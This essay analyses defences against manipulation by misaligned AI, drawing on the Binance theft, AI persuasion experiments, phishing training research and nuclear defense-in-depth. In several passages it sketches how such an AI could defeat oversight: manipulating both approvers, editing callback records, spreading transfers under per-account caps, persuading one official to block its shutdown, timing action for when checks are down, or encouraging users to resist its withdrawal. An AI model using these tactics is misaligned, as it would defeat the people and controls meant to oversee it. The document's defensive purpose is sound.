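An AI system that nobody is looking for can wait as long as it likes, but a delay can still help because it gives a clerk who felt rushed at noon a night to think. However, the AI system can easily keep up the pressure overnight, offering friendly reassurance and answering every doubt, and it can do this with thousands of people at once. The criminals who defrauded Arup managed it with one employee. The risk of such pressure is another reason to have someone outside the conversation review the payment during the delay.

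If a request needs two approvers, the system can try to manipulate both. It could tailor a different argument to each person's job and worries while keeping the two accounts consistent. Human fraudsters can do this too, but it takes research and a good memory. The approvers' best protection is to talk to each other in a way the system can't read or edit, which might mean meeting in person.

The situation is worse when both approvers consult the AI system. If two managers each ask the same assistant whether an invoice matches the contract, neither has been careless by the usual standards, but both approvals depend on that assistant's answers.

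Calling back on a known number can fail in a similar way. The clerk takes the number from the company's records, and an AI system that maintains those records could change it. An AI agent might also answer the supplier's phone. If that agent has access to the supplier's real accounts, its answer still helps detect fraud by an outsider. It helps less if both companies use the same model and that model is misaligned.

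Limits resist manipulation best, because they stay the same no matter how persuasive a request is. But a cap of $10,000 per account does little to restrain an agent that manages 5,000 accounts, since it could move $50 million without breaking the rule. A bank would also need to cap the total that one AI system can move in a day, and enforce that cap with software the system can't modify.

### Binance, and what happens when a company delegates to AI

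Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the company's explanation of how the thieves got in. In June, an engineer installed a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the thieves had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they invited one of those colleagues to interview at a fake company and asked that colleague to download a coding test that contained malware.

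On October 20, the thieves used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of two more engineers. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that they found a digital pass there for installing programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious program, which gave them access to the service that signs transactions. They then moved 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes.

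Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the victim's AI was the new element, rather than the attacker's. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the other steps were classic and needed no AI model. The accounts describe the AI tool as a way of reaching more computers and don't mention it approving any withdrawal, so the theft isn't evidence that an AI second approver failed. It does suggest that a company can lose a human check when it gives a tool wide access. A human colleague asked to help open two other engineers' computers might have wondered why, or called them, but the thieves apparently didn't have to persuade anyone at that step.

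A misaligned tool with the same access could do the same harm without a thief hijacking it. The remedy is much the same in both cases: have a person approve any new access the tool obtains, or give it too little access to obtain more.

Binance's wallets also had a software version of the two-person rule, called distributed signing, in which no single key is enough to authorize a transaction. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The thieves didn't need them, because they could submit transactions to the service that did the signing. If several signers automatically accept whatever the same service sends, an attacker needs to control only that service.

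The malware might have done less damage if the engineer had opened the coding test on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterward. Segal recommends running unknown code this way because it protects people who haven't noticed anything wrong. Segal also notes that an engineer who becomes suspicious after a secret job interview has a personal reason to say nothing. There is no sign that this happened at Binance. But a delay does little good if the only person with doubts is afraid to mention them, so companies should promise beforehand not to punish such reports.

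#### AI agents as approvers

A company tired of slow approvals might have a second AI agent approve requests instead. The agent can compare every invoice with every contract and apply the same test each time, so it may well catch more ordinary fraud than a bored manager would. Its value against a misaligned AI depends on how different it is from the agent making the request, because two copies of the same model could share a flaw or a goal.

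One compromise is to let the checking agent block payments but not release them, so that a person still has to approve whatever it lets through. A misaligned agent could hold up honest payments, which suppliers would soon complain about, but it couldn't send money by itself. The person may stop looking carefully, though, because the agent has already checked. Planted test payments would help here too, if the agent deliberately let some through for the person to catch.

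#### Competitors who skip the check

Friction costs money, and a company that removes it can undercut one that keeps it. Before the British reimbursement rule, a voluntary code covered about 90% of the relevant payments. According to Frontier Economics, members of the code reimbursed 68% of the money customers lost to APP scams in 2023. Firms outside it reimbursed 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee. These firms had much less reason to spend on preventing scams. Once the rule applied to everyone, a firm could no longer save on refunds by staying out of the code.

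Governments could treat AI agents the same way. If companies had to cover the losses whenever their agents approved fraudulent payments, they would all have a reason to keep a human check on large payments. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the British rule for December 2026, although the roadmap is about scams in general, not AI agents.

Liability works less well for the harms that most worry people who study misaligned AI. A bank can estimate its yearly losses from fraud and compare them with the cost of checks. It can't estimate the chance that its agent will help an AI system get out of human control, and no company could pay for the resulting damage. A rule based on ordinary losses will therefore produce too little friction for actions that rarely involve fraud but could let an AI system do great harm, such as giving an agent control over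 other agents. A regulator would have to require human approval for those actions directly.

### Friction in an emergency

Checks that slow down a thief can also delay the response to a theft. Binance suspended withdrawals after it noticed the theft, but the thieves had used the signing service to create authorizations that worked outside the normal withdrawal system. The company had to devise a procedure for canceling them while the theft was still going on. Radar Digital explains that distributed signing made this harder because no single key could cancel the authorizations at once. The last unauthorized transfer came almost four hours after the first.

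A two-person rule makes it harder to deceive an institution into acting, but easier to deceive it into doing nothing. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of persuading any one official, and the officials decide independently. If it wants them to release money and both must agree, its chance is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If it wants to prevent its own shutdown, which also needs both signatures, it has to persuade only one of them to refuse, and its chance rises to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

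So stopping something should usually follow a different rule from starting it. At Singapore's banks, a new digital token takes at least 12 hours to activate, but a customer who suspects fraud can freeze the account immediately with a "kill switch." American stock exchanges go further by making the halt automatic, so there is nobody to persuade. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading usually halts for 15 minutes, under a rule that the exchanges and their regulator agreed on long in advance.

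An organization that runs powerful AI agents could make similar arrangements in advance. It would name people who may each stop an agent alone, and deputies for when those people are asleep. It would also decide which events require a stop, how staff confirm that a stop order is real, and who can restart the agent. Staff should practice the whole procedure, including the technical steps, so that they know how to carry out a stop order.

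Giving one person the power to shut systems down creates a new target for manipulation. A criminal could fake an alarm to shut down a competitor, and a misaligned AI might benefit if someone switched off the system that monitors it. A shutdown that one person can trigger should therefore be short and easy to reverse, and extending it should require a second approval. It should also apply only to the agents, so that an employee acting alone can halt an agent's work at any hour but can't turn off the monitoring.

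## Media literacy, training and warnings

A delay or a second signature can protect a company even when an employee believes a lie. Media literacy, training and warnings are meant to stop the employee from believing it, or at least from acting on it. The more persuasive AI systems are, the more effective these measures need to be. Researchers have measured AI persuasiveness in very large experiments since late 2024.

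### How far a conversation with an AI moves people

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points compared with a control group.

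The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect to almost 11 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the person's mind most, then sent that reply. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Giving the model information about the person's background and views added less than one point.

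In the experiment, greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. This complicates the design of courses on manipulation, because people might learn to watch for emotional language and flattery, while the most effective conversations read more like briefings.

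A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Across 18,978 conversations, the models moved opinions by about 13 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by about 8. The gap remained after the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them, but it closed when the models had to write at the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. Under that limit, the models lost almost a third of their effect and only tied with the coached debaters. A company could similarly limit how much text an AI agent may send to the person approving its requests, though nobody seems to have tested this as a defense.

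Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring about elections and public opinion, but less so about a bank officer, whom an AI system might need to persuade only until the payment goes through.

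### Changing an opinion and getting someone to break a rule

People often hold opinions without acting on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments involving 14,779 British adults, AI models asked participants to sign real petitions with their own names and e-mail addresses. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

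The information-heavy approach was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it increased signing mainly among those who did, so it seems to have been good at getting sympathizers to act.

The results were similar for donations. In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

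Nobody in these experiments had to deceive an employer, ignore a procedure or risk a job, so the 19.7 points for signing a petition they liked can't be applied to a bank employee asked to release money against the rules. A sense of duty probably makes people harder to manipulate, but manipulators can also exploit it. Social engineers usually try to make the harmful act look like part of the job, and the Arup employee believed the chief financial officer had ordered the transfers. If AI systems are best at mobilizing people who already half agree, the most vulnerable approvers are those who have long thought that requiring a second signature is a waste of time.

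### Courses and inoculation: better judgment or less trust

If people believe fewer false claims after a media-literacy course, they may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or they may just believe less of everything. Researchers separate the two by measuring discernment, which is how much more people believe accurate items than misleading ones. In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), for instance, participants used a five-point scale to rate the credibility of news photographs, some with accurate captions and some with captions that took the picture out of context.

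Suppose someone rates accurate posts 4 and misleading posts 3. If a course lowers only the second rating, to 2, the gap doubles and the person has become better at telling the two apart. If it lowers both ratings by a point, the person falls for fewer misleading posts, but the gap hasn't changed.

The best-known trial of simple tips is Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, which tested advice that Facebook had shown its users. In the United States, the share of people who rated false headlines as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Belief in mainstream headlines also fell, but by less, so people became better at telling the two apart. This improvement was smaller several weeks later, and the researchers found none among people in a largely rural part of northern India.

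Results for fake images are similarly mixed. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that a single set of brief tips made people better at spotting AI-made images without making them more suspicious of real ones. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people who were repeatedly shown the typical flaws of synthetic images became more likely to call any image synthetic.

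Inoculation shows people a weakened form of a trick in advance and explains how it works, so that they recognize it later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, and ran some of them as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers answered a one-question quiz within a day and recognized the technique about 5% better on average than people who hadn't seen the video. The gain was small, but the videos were cheap and could reach millions of people.

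Inoculation games have done worse at preserving trust in true news. In *Bad News*, players pose as producers of false stories and learn manipulation techniques by using them. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that players had become more inclined to call any item false, including true ones.

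General distrust is a poor defense against a misaligned AI and could even help it. Christiano describes a crisis in which a confused public doesn't know whom to blame. That scenario depends on people doubting true warnings as much as false ones. A technician who has learned to suspect every message may also ignore a real order to shut a system down.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to conversations with an AI system. If someone notices that the system has presented a false choice, it can apologize and try something else, which a headline or video can't do.

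Courses that teach people to verify what they see may therefore stay useful longer than courses that teach them to spot manipulation. The course in *Closing the Motivation Gap* taught manual verification, and the researchers then asked participants whether they would use reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared. Demir did a similar check when he ran the suspicious code. But the study also found that incentives improved both discernment and checking, so some people evidently can check but don't bother.

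### Labels and warnings

A warning can appear next to a lie, while a media literacy course may have ended months before someone sees it. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a label the week before the requirement took effect, with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies.

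Labeling the chatbot as an AI did not make it less persuasive. The chatbot moved opinions by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 points without it. Almost all the participants who saw the label remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group said so, including the group that saw no label.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide that it was trying to persuade. The effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The experiment measured how far their opinions moved, not which claims they rejected, so it doesn't show whether they became better judges of the arguments or resisted some good ones too.

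This kind of disclosure could work well against campaigns or companies that use AI to persuade, if the law forced them to be honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the disclosure is only as good as what the company reports. The problem is worse with a misaligned AI, because the goal that matters wouldn't be in its instructions, and the company may report everything it knows and still leave that goal out. A company could warn users that any AI system might have aims its makers don't know about, but the same warning would appear on every chatbot, and people would probably stop reading it.

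Labels also depend on somebody attaching them, and the agent that argued with Demir had no reason to.

Warnings on particular messages have a better record. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment in which a large company sent simulated phishing e-mails to more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Some employees saw a short notice above the e-mail saying it looked suspicious. Employees without the notice took 2,994 dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake site, compared with 998 among those who saw it. A longer notice that listed the reasons for suspicion worked about as well.

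The company added these notices only to its own fake e-mails, so some employees may have learned that a notice meant the e-mail was a test. In ordinary use, a filter has to detect something odd about a message before it can add a notice, and it may detect nothing odd when a misaligned AI writes from a real colleague's account.

### Phishing training at work

Phishing tests are the closest thing to a large experiment on whether people resist manipulation at work. The employer sends a fake phishing e-mail, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. This "embedded" training is based on the idea that people learn best right after getting something wrong (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024).

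The most careful trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes eight months of monthly phishing tests on 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly divided into five groups. Four groups received different kinds of training when they clicked a link, and the fifth saw only an error page. Across ten e-mails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one.

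The choice of e-mail affected the click rate far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker who switched from the first to the second would raise the click rate by about 29 percentage points, while the training lowered it by less than two. Sending repeated e-mails also helped the attacker, and by the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

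This is partly because hardly anyone was learning. Most people don't click in a given month, so they see no training, and over half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later e-mail, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had just taken the hospital's compulsory annual course clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

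Other workplaces have had similar results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 participants at a financial technology firm and found that neither lectures nor interactive exercises significantly changed how often people clicked on or reported phishing emails. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, voluntary training backfired, with 2,730 dangerous actions in the trained half of the staff and 2,155 in the other half. This may be because the training page reassured employees. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

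Several earlier studies were more favorable to training. But Ho and colleagues note that many of them took place in laboratories or had no untrained group for comparison. Without that group, a run of easier e-mails toward the end of a study can look like learning. The newer trials are better evidence, at least about training as companies usually deliver it.

The usual lessons may be even less useful against AI. The training in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) covers nine warning signs, including generic greetings, a lack of personal detail, misspelled web addresses and grammatical errors. The paper's fake e-mails contain few grammatical errors, because plausible workplace phishing often has none. An AI system can easily avoid most of these signs, which is another reason to prefer rules, such as calling back, that don't require anyone to judge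 the writing.

Some people will always click on phishing links, so an employer can also make clicking less harmful. Passkeys, for example, protect people who have already fallen for the message.

### Why click rates mislead

Companies usually judge training by the click rate. Like falling fraud losses, a falling click rate can exaggerate the protection against an AI system that needs only one success. Suppose an AI system can make 500 independent attempts to deceive a company's staff, each with a 1% chance of success. It is almost certain to succeed at least once. If training cuts that chance, and with it the click rate, by 90%, which is far better than any of these trials achieved, the system still has about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

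A campaign is less likely to succeed if employees report what they see. Suppose each attempt also has a 5% chance that someone reports it and the company shuts the whole campaign down. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a shutdown is five times as likely as a success, so the campaign succeeds before it is shut down one time in six. If the chance of success is 0.1%, that falls to one time in 51.

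| Chance of success per attempt | Eventual success, no reporting | Eventual success, 5% chance of a report that ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 2% |

So the same training is worth much more in a company where people report manipulation attempts. Better reporting also helps by itself. If each attempt still had a 1% chance of success but the chance of a decisive report rose from 5% to 20%, the manipulator's chance of eventually succeeding would fall from 17% to about 5%.

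*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 192,840 simulated phishing e-mails that a university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of them and reported 5.6%. At those rates, if the e-mails had gone out one at a time and the first report had ended the campaign, a click would have come before any report roughly two times in three. Rozema and Davis looked at the actual order of events and found that a report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of the combinations of e-mail and employee group.

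Reports can also arrive quickly. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, about a tenth came within five minutes of the e-mail's delivery. They estimate that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing e-mail, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, they reported real phishing from 252 large campaigns, which comprised 28,830 e-mails in total. Software sorted most of the reports, so only one or two a day needed a person's attention.

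Employers can make suspicious e-mails easier to report by adding a button to the e-mail program. Lain and colleagues found that people who were told they had caught something were more likely to report again. Hydari and colleagues found that someone who clicked on one test e-mail was more likely to click on the next, even after accounting for some people's general tendency to click more. Training pages that explicitly urged people to report, or that appealed to emotion and simple rules of thumb, largely removed this effect. Pages that pointed out the clues in the e-mail slightly strengthened it.

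An AI system could try to get ahead of any report by sending all 500 messages at once. A report would then help only with the messages that nobody had opened yet, though a sudden burst is also easier for a filter to catch. Or the system could make every message different, so that 20 reports look like unrelated nuisances. Reporting helps least when an attacker spends a long time on someone who believes the story, as happened at Arup.

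### The assistant people consult every day

People trained to report phishing are unlikely to report an assistant that has been useful all year. Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, a guide for the general public, points out that chatbots can remember earlier conversations and adapt to how a user responds. A trusted assistant may therefore have a record of what its user worries about and which arguments have worked before.

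A shopping experiment suggests that a helpful AI assistant can steer people's choices without most of them noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22% picked one, about what chance would produce. Of those who talked to an AI assistant told to promote the sponsored books, 61% did, and only 22% of that group said they had noticed any bias.

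Another group read a warning that the assistant would promote certain books, each of which was labeled "Sponsored". In this group, 56% still chose a promoted book, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Disclosure halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, but their warning quoted the exact position the chatbot would argue for and its instruction to hide its purpose. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" may reasonably think the book could still be good. People also have less reason to resist when little depends on the choice.

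The most useful result for defenders is that an assistant instructed to be subtle was less persuasive. Only 15% of its group noticed any bias, but the share choosing a sponsored book dropped to 41%, which erased about half of the assistant's advantage over the search page. A misaligned assistant that had to avoid suspicion might lose influence in the same way, so an employer that regularly reviewed its assistant's advice could limit manipulation even without detecting it. But 41% is still almost twice the rate on the search page, and small pushes can add up over a year of daily advice.

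Neither the shopping experiment nor the political ones tested trust built up over time. The shoppers had met the assistant only minutes before, and in the political experiments persuader and participant were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effects. The fading they measured over ten months is therefore little reassurance about an assistant that can return to the subject every day.

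#### Attachment to a model

Some users come to care about the assistant itself. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers didn't control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

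There is better evidence that a chatbot can exploit such feelings. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In more than a third of farewells, the app tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, replies like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Many people stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. A chatbot could also use guilt to pursue goals beyond keeping someone in a chat.

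Users' attachment to a model has already changed a company's decision about it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with its successor, GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o organized the protests. The users had their own reasons and knew they were defending an AI.

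No course or label would have changed the protesters' minds, because they weren't mistaken about anything that either could correct. If a company had to withdraw a model because it was dangerous, it might face the same protest with much more at stake, and the model could encourage it. The company could have a replacement ready that keeps users' conversations and settings, so that they lose less. It could also make sure that the people who decide on a shutdown don't rely on that model for advice or companionship.

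## Defense in depth: when several weak defenses add up

Phishing training that lowers the click rate by less than two percentage points is a poor defense by itself, and so is a second approver who rarely reads what they sign. Nuclear engineers similarly have to build safe plants out of equipment and people that sometimes fail. They use defense in depth, which means having several defenses so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. How well this works against manipulation depends largely on whether the defenses tend to fail at the same time.

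### Levels, backups and holes

Early reactor designers put several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world, such as the metal cladding around the fuel and the containment structure around the reactor. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how engineers later organized the protection of those barriers into five levels, each there in case the earlier ones fail. Cautious design prevents most faults, and control systems catch many of the rest. If a fault leads to an accident, safety systems such as emergency cooling protect the core. Staff have procedures for limiting a severe accident, and authorities outside the plant have plans to shelter or evacuate people.

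Redundancy, which is narrower than defense in depth, means having more than one way to do the same job, such as a second pump that can take over from the first. The IAEA treats it as one way to make safety systems reliable. Two clerks who compare the same invoice with the same contract provide redundancy. A clerk's check, a cap on payments and a procedure for recovering stolen money form a defense in depth, because each limits the harm from what the previous one missed.

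Resilience also includes keeping the work going. The psychologist James Reason describes a resilient system as one that can withstand its dangers and still achieve its objectives. A company that stops all payments after a scare is safe from payment fraud, but it isn't resilient, because its suppliers go unpaid.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) popularized the best-known picture of layered defense, in which each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, such as a clerk skipping a callback. Others come from what he calls latent conditions, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can go unnoticed for years.

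Latent conditions matter most for layered defenses because one decision can weaken several layers. If a manager tells a finance department to process twice as many invoices a day, clerks will skip more callbacks and second approvers will read less carefully.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a fraudulent payment has to get past a callback, a second approver and a bank's review, and each check misses 20% of such payments. If the failures are independent, all three checks miss the same payment only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so together they stop more than 99% of fraudulent payments.

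Now suppose a tenth of each check's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs 2% of the time, and each check fails for its own reasons another 18% of the time. All three fail for their own reasons about 0.6% of the time (0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18). Adding the 2% gives a combined failure rate of about 2.6%, more than three times the rate for independent checks.

| Share of each check's failures that comes from one common cause | Chance that all three checks fail |
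|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| A tenth | 2.6% |
| Half | 10% |
| All | 20% |

A fourth check with the same weakness would lower the 2.6% only to about 2.1%, and no number of such checks could bring it below 2%. Removing the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6% without any new checks.

Engineers call this common-cause failure: one event or weakness defeats several defenses at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a fuller version of the same calculation, which also includes causes that defeat only two of three components. It estimates the shared portion from many years of equipment failures at reactors. The tenth in the example above is only an assumption, and a company would struggle to measure the real figure for its own checks. Even for reactors, the IAEA lists common-cause effects as difficult to quantify.

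People are tempted to assume that defenses fail independently because the assumption produces impressive figures. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that US regulators expect safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. No one can test a part for that long, so engineers test components separately and multiply their failure rates. But they also can't run a test long enough to confirm that the components are independent enough to justify the result. A bank that multiplies the failure rates of its fraud checks is also assuming independence it hasn't confirmed.

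### What could defeat several checks at once

In 1982, a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The aviation industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Downer uses this and other accidents to show how supposedly separate systems can fail together. Several of these accidents have close parallels in fraud prevention.

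The guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down in 1996 when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. An identical backup shut down for the same reason. A company could have the same problem if its spam filter, invoice-checking agent and managers' assistant all ran on the same AI model. A message that misled one might mislead them all, and if the model were misaligned, all three checks could fail without any message from outside.

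Using models from different developers should help, but probably less than it seems. Downer notes that separate design teams with similar training and instructions tend to produce similar designs. In experiments, systems with different designs were safer than identical copies, but less safe than fully independent systems would have been.

Checks that look different can also share a hidden weakness. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps failed because of their packing, the material that seals the pump shaft. Similarly, when a human approver relies on an AI approver's summary, both checks depend on the AI.

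Tired staff can weaken several checks too. Several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 airliner because the same maintenance workers had left the oil-line seals off all three. At a small bank, the same four people might answer callbacks, review held payments and read phishing reports, so all three checks would suffer in a busy week. Gregoire argues in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that fences and sensors aren't independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and somebody still has to respond. Similarly, an overnight hold or a button for reporting phishing accomplishes little if nobody has time to look into the case.

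A shared identity database is another possible weak point. A company might use one supplier register to look up callback numbers, check account names and decide who may approve changes. Anyone who altered that register could make all three checks confirm a false account.

Some evidence from nuclear reactors suggests that separating defenses helps. The NRC's preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. A bank could apply this by giving its callback team its own manager and copy of the contact records. This would cost money, but it might add more protection than another check by the same people.

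### An opponent that picks its moment

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in each layer of defense open and close at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the metaphor draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That makes sense for hospital errors, which no one plans, but a thief or a misaligned AI system might wait until the holes line up.

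Suppose each of a bank's three checks is out of action on a random 20% of days because of staff shortages or software faults. All three are out on 0.8% of days, or about three days a year. A mistaken payment, which could happen on any day, has a 0.8% chance of falling on one of those days. The same checks offer much less protection against an opponent that knows which days those are, because it can wait for the next one and be certain to succeed.

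The opponent does have to find out which days those are. An outsider might need to make test payments, and each one could lead to a report. An AI agent that manages the staff calendar would already have that information.

The IAEA says that having several defenses doesn't justify continuing to operate a nuclear plant when one is missing. A bank that followed this rule strictly would suspend large payments whenever any check was out, which in this example would be almost half of days. It could instead suspend them only when two or more checks were out, about one day in ten, so that an attacker would always face at least two working checks.

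Accident records also can't show how a defense will perform against an attack nobody has tried. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) observes that a security system has to withstand intelligent people who may think of something its designers didn't. Designers therefore use red teams, groups that play attackers, to look for weaknesses. Against manipulation, a red team should attack all the layers together, because testing them one at a time could miss the shared database or the bad week.

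### Can more guards make a site less secure?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Adding guards can weaken a defense, partly because a guard can be an accomplice. Suppose each guard has a 30% chance of missing an intruder and a 1% chance of being an insider who can disable the whole defense. One guard fails about 31% of the time and four fail about 4.7% of the time, but a fifth raises the figure to 5.1%, and with ten it is nearly 10%. Almost all of the risk with ten guards comes from the chance that at least one is an insider.

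Insiders are a serious problem in practice. Sagan and Bunn found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Sagan and Bunn's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* discusses Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister killed by her own bodyguards in 1984.

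People may also do less when they know that others are checking. The design researcher Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the large number of reviewers was part of the problem.

Finally, extra protection can encourage people to take more risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their objections to the launch after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold stiffened both seals. Other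 researchers explain the decision differently, including the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who emphasizes how NASA's own rules had led it to accept risky launches as normal.

Bunn agrees that planners shouldn't treat guards as interchangeable, but replies that Sagan's argument is only a warning and doesn't establish that more guards would make any particular site less secure. In Sagan's model of shirking, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so guards who would each be 75% effective alone are useless in a group of six. Bunn instead supposes that each extra guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, in which case total protection rises much higher and never collapses. No public data show which version is closer to the truth, so Bunn recommends measuring how guard forces of different sizes perform in mock attacks.

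A larger guard force can also protect itself better against insiders, because it has enough people to require that nobody does a critical job alone. One traitor among 20 guards also matters less in a fight than one among five. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) likewise argues that Sagan's article overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Insider risk made security improve at first and then fall, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not make security fall. The simulation assumed that the organization hired more guards without getting better at supervising them, so the result depends partly on a mistake that a careful organization could avoid.

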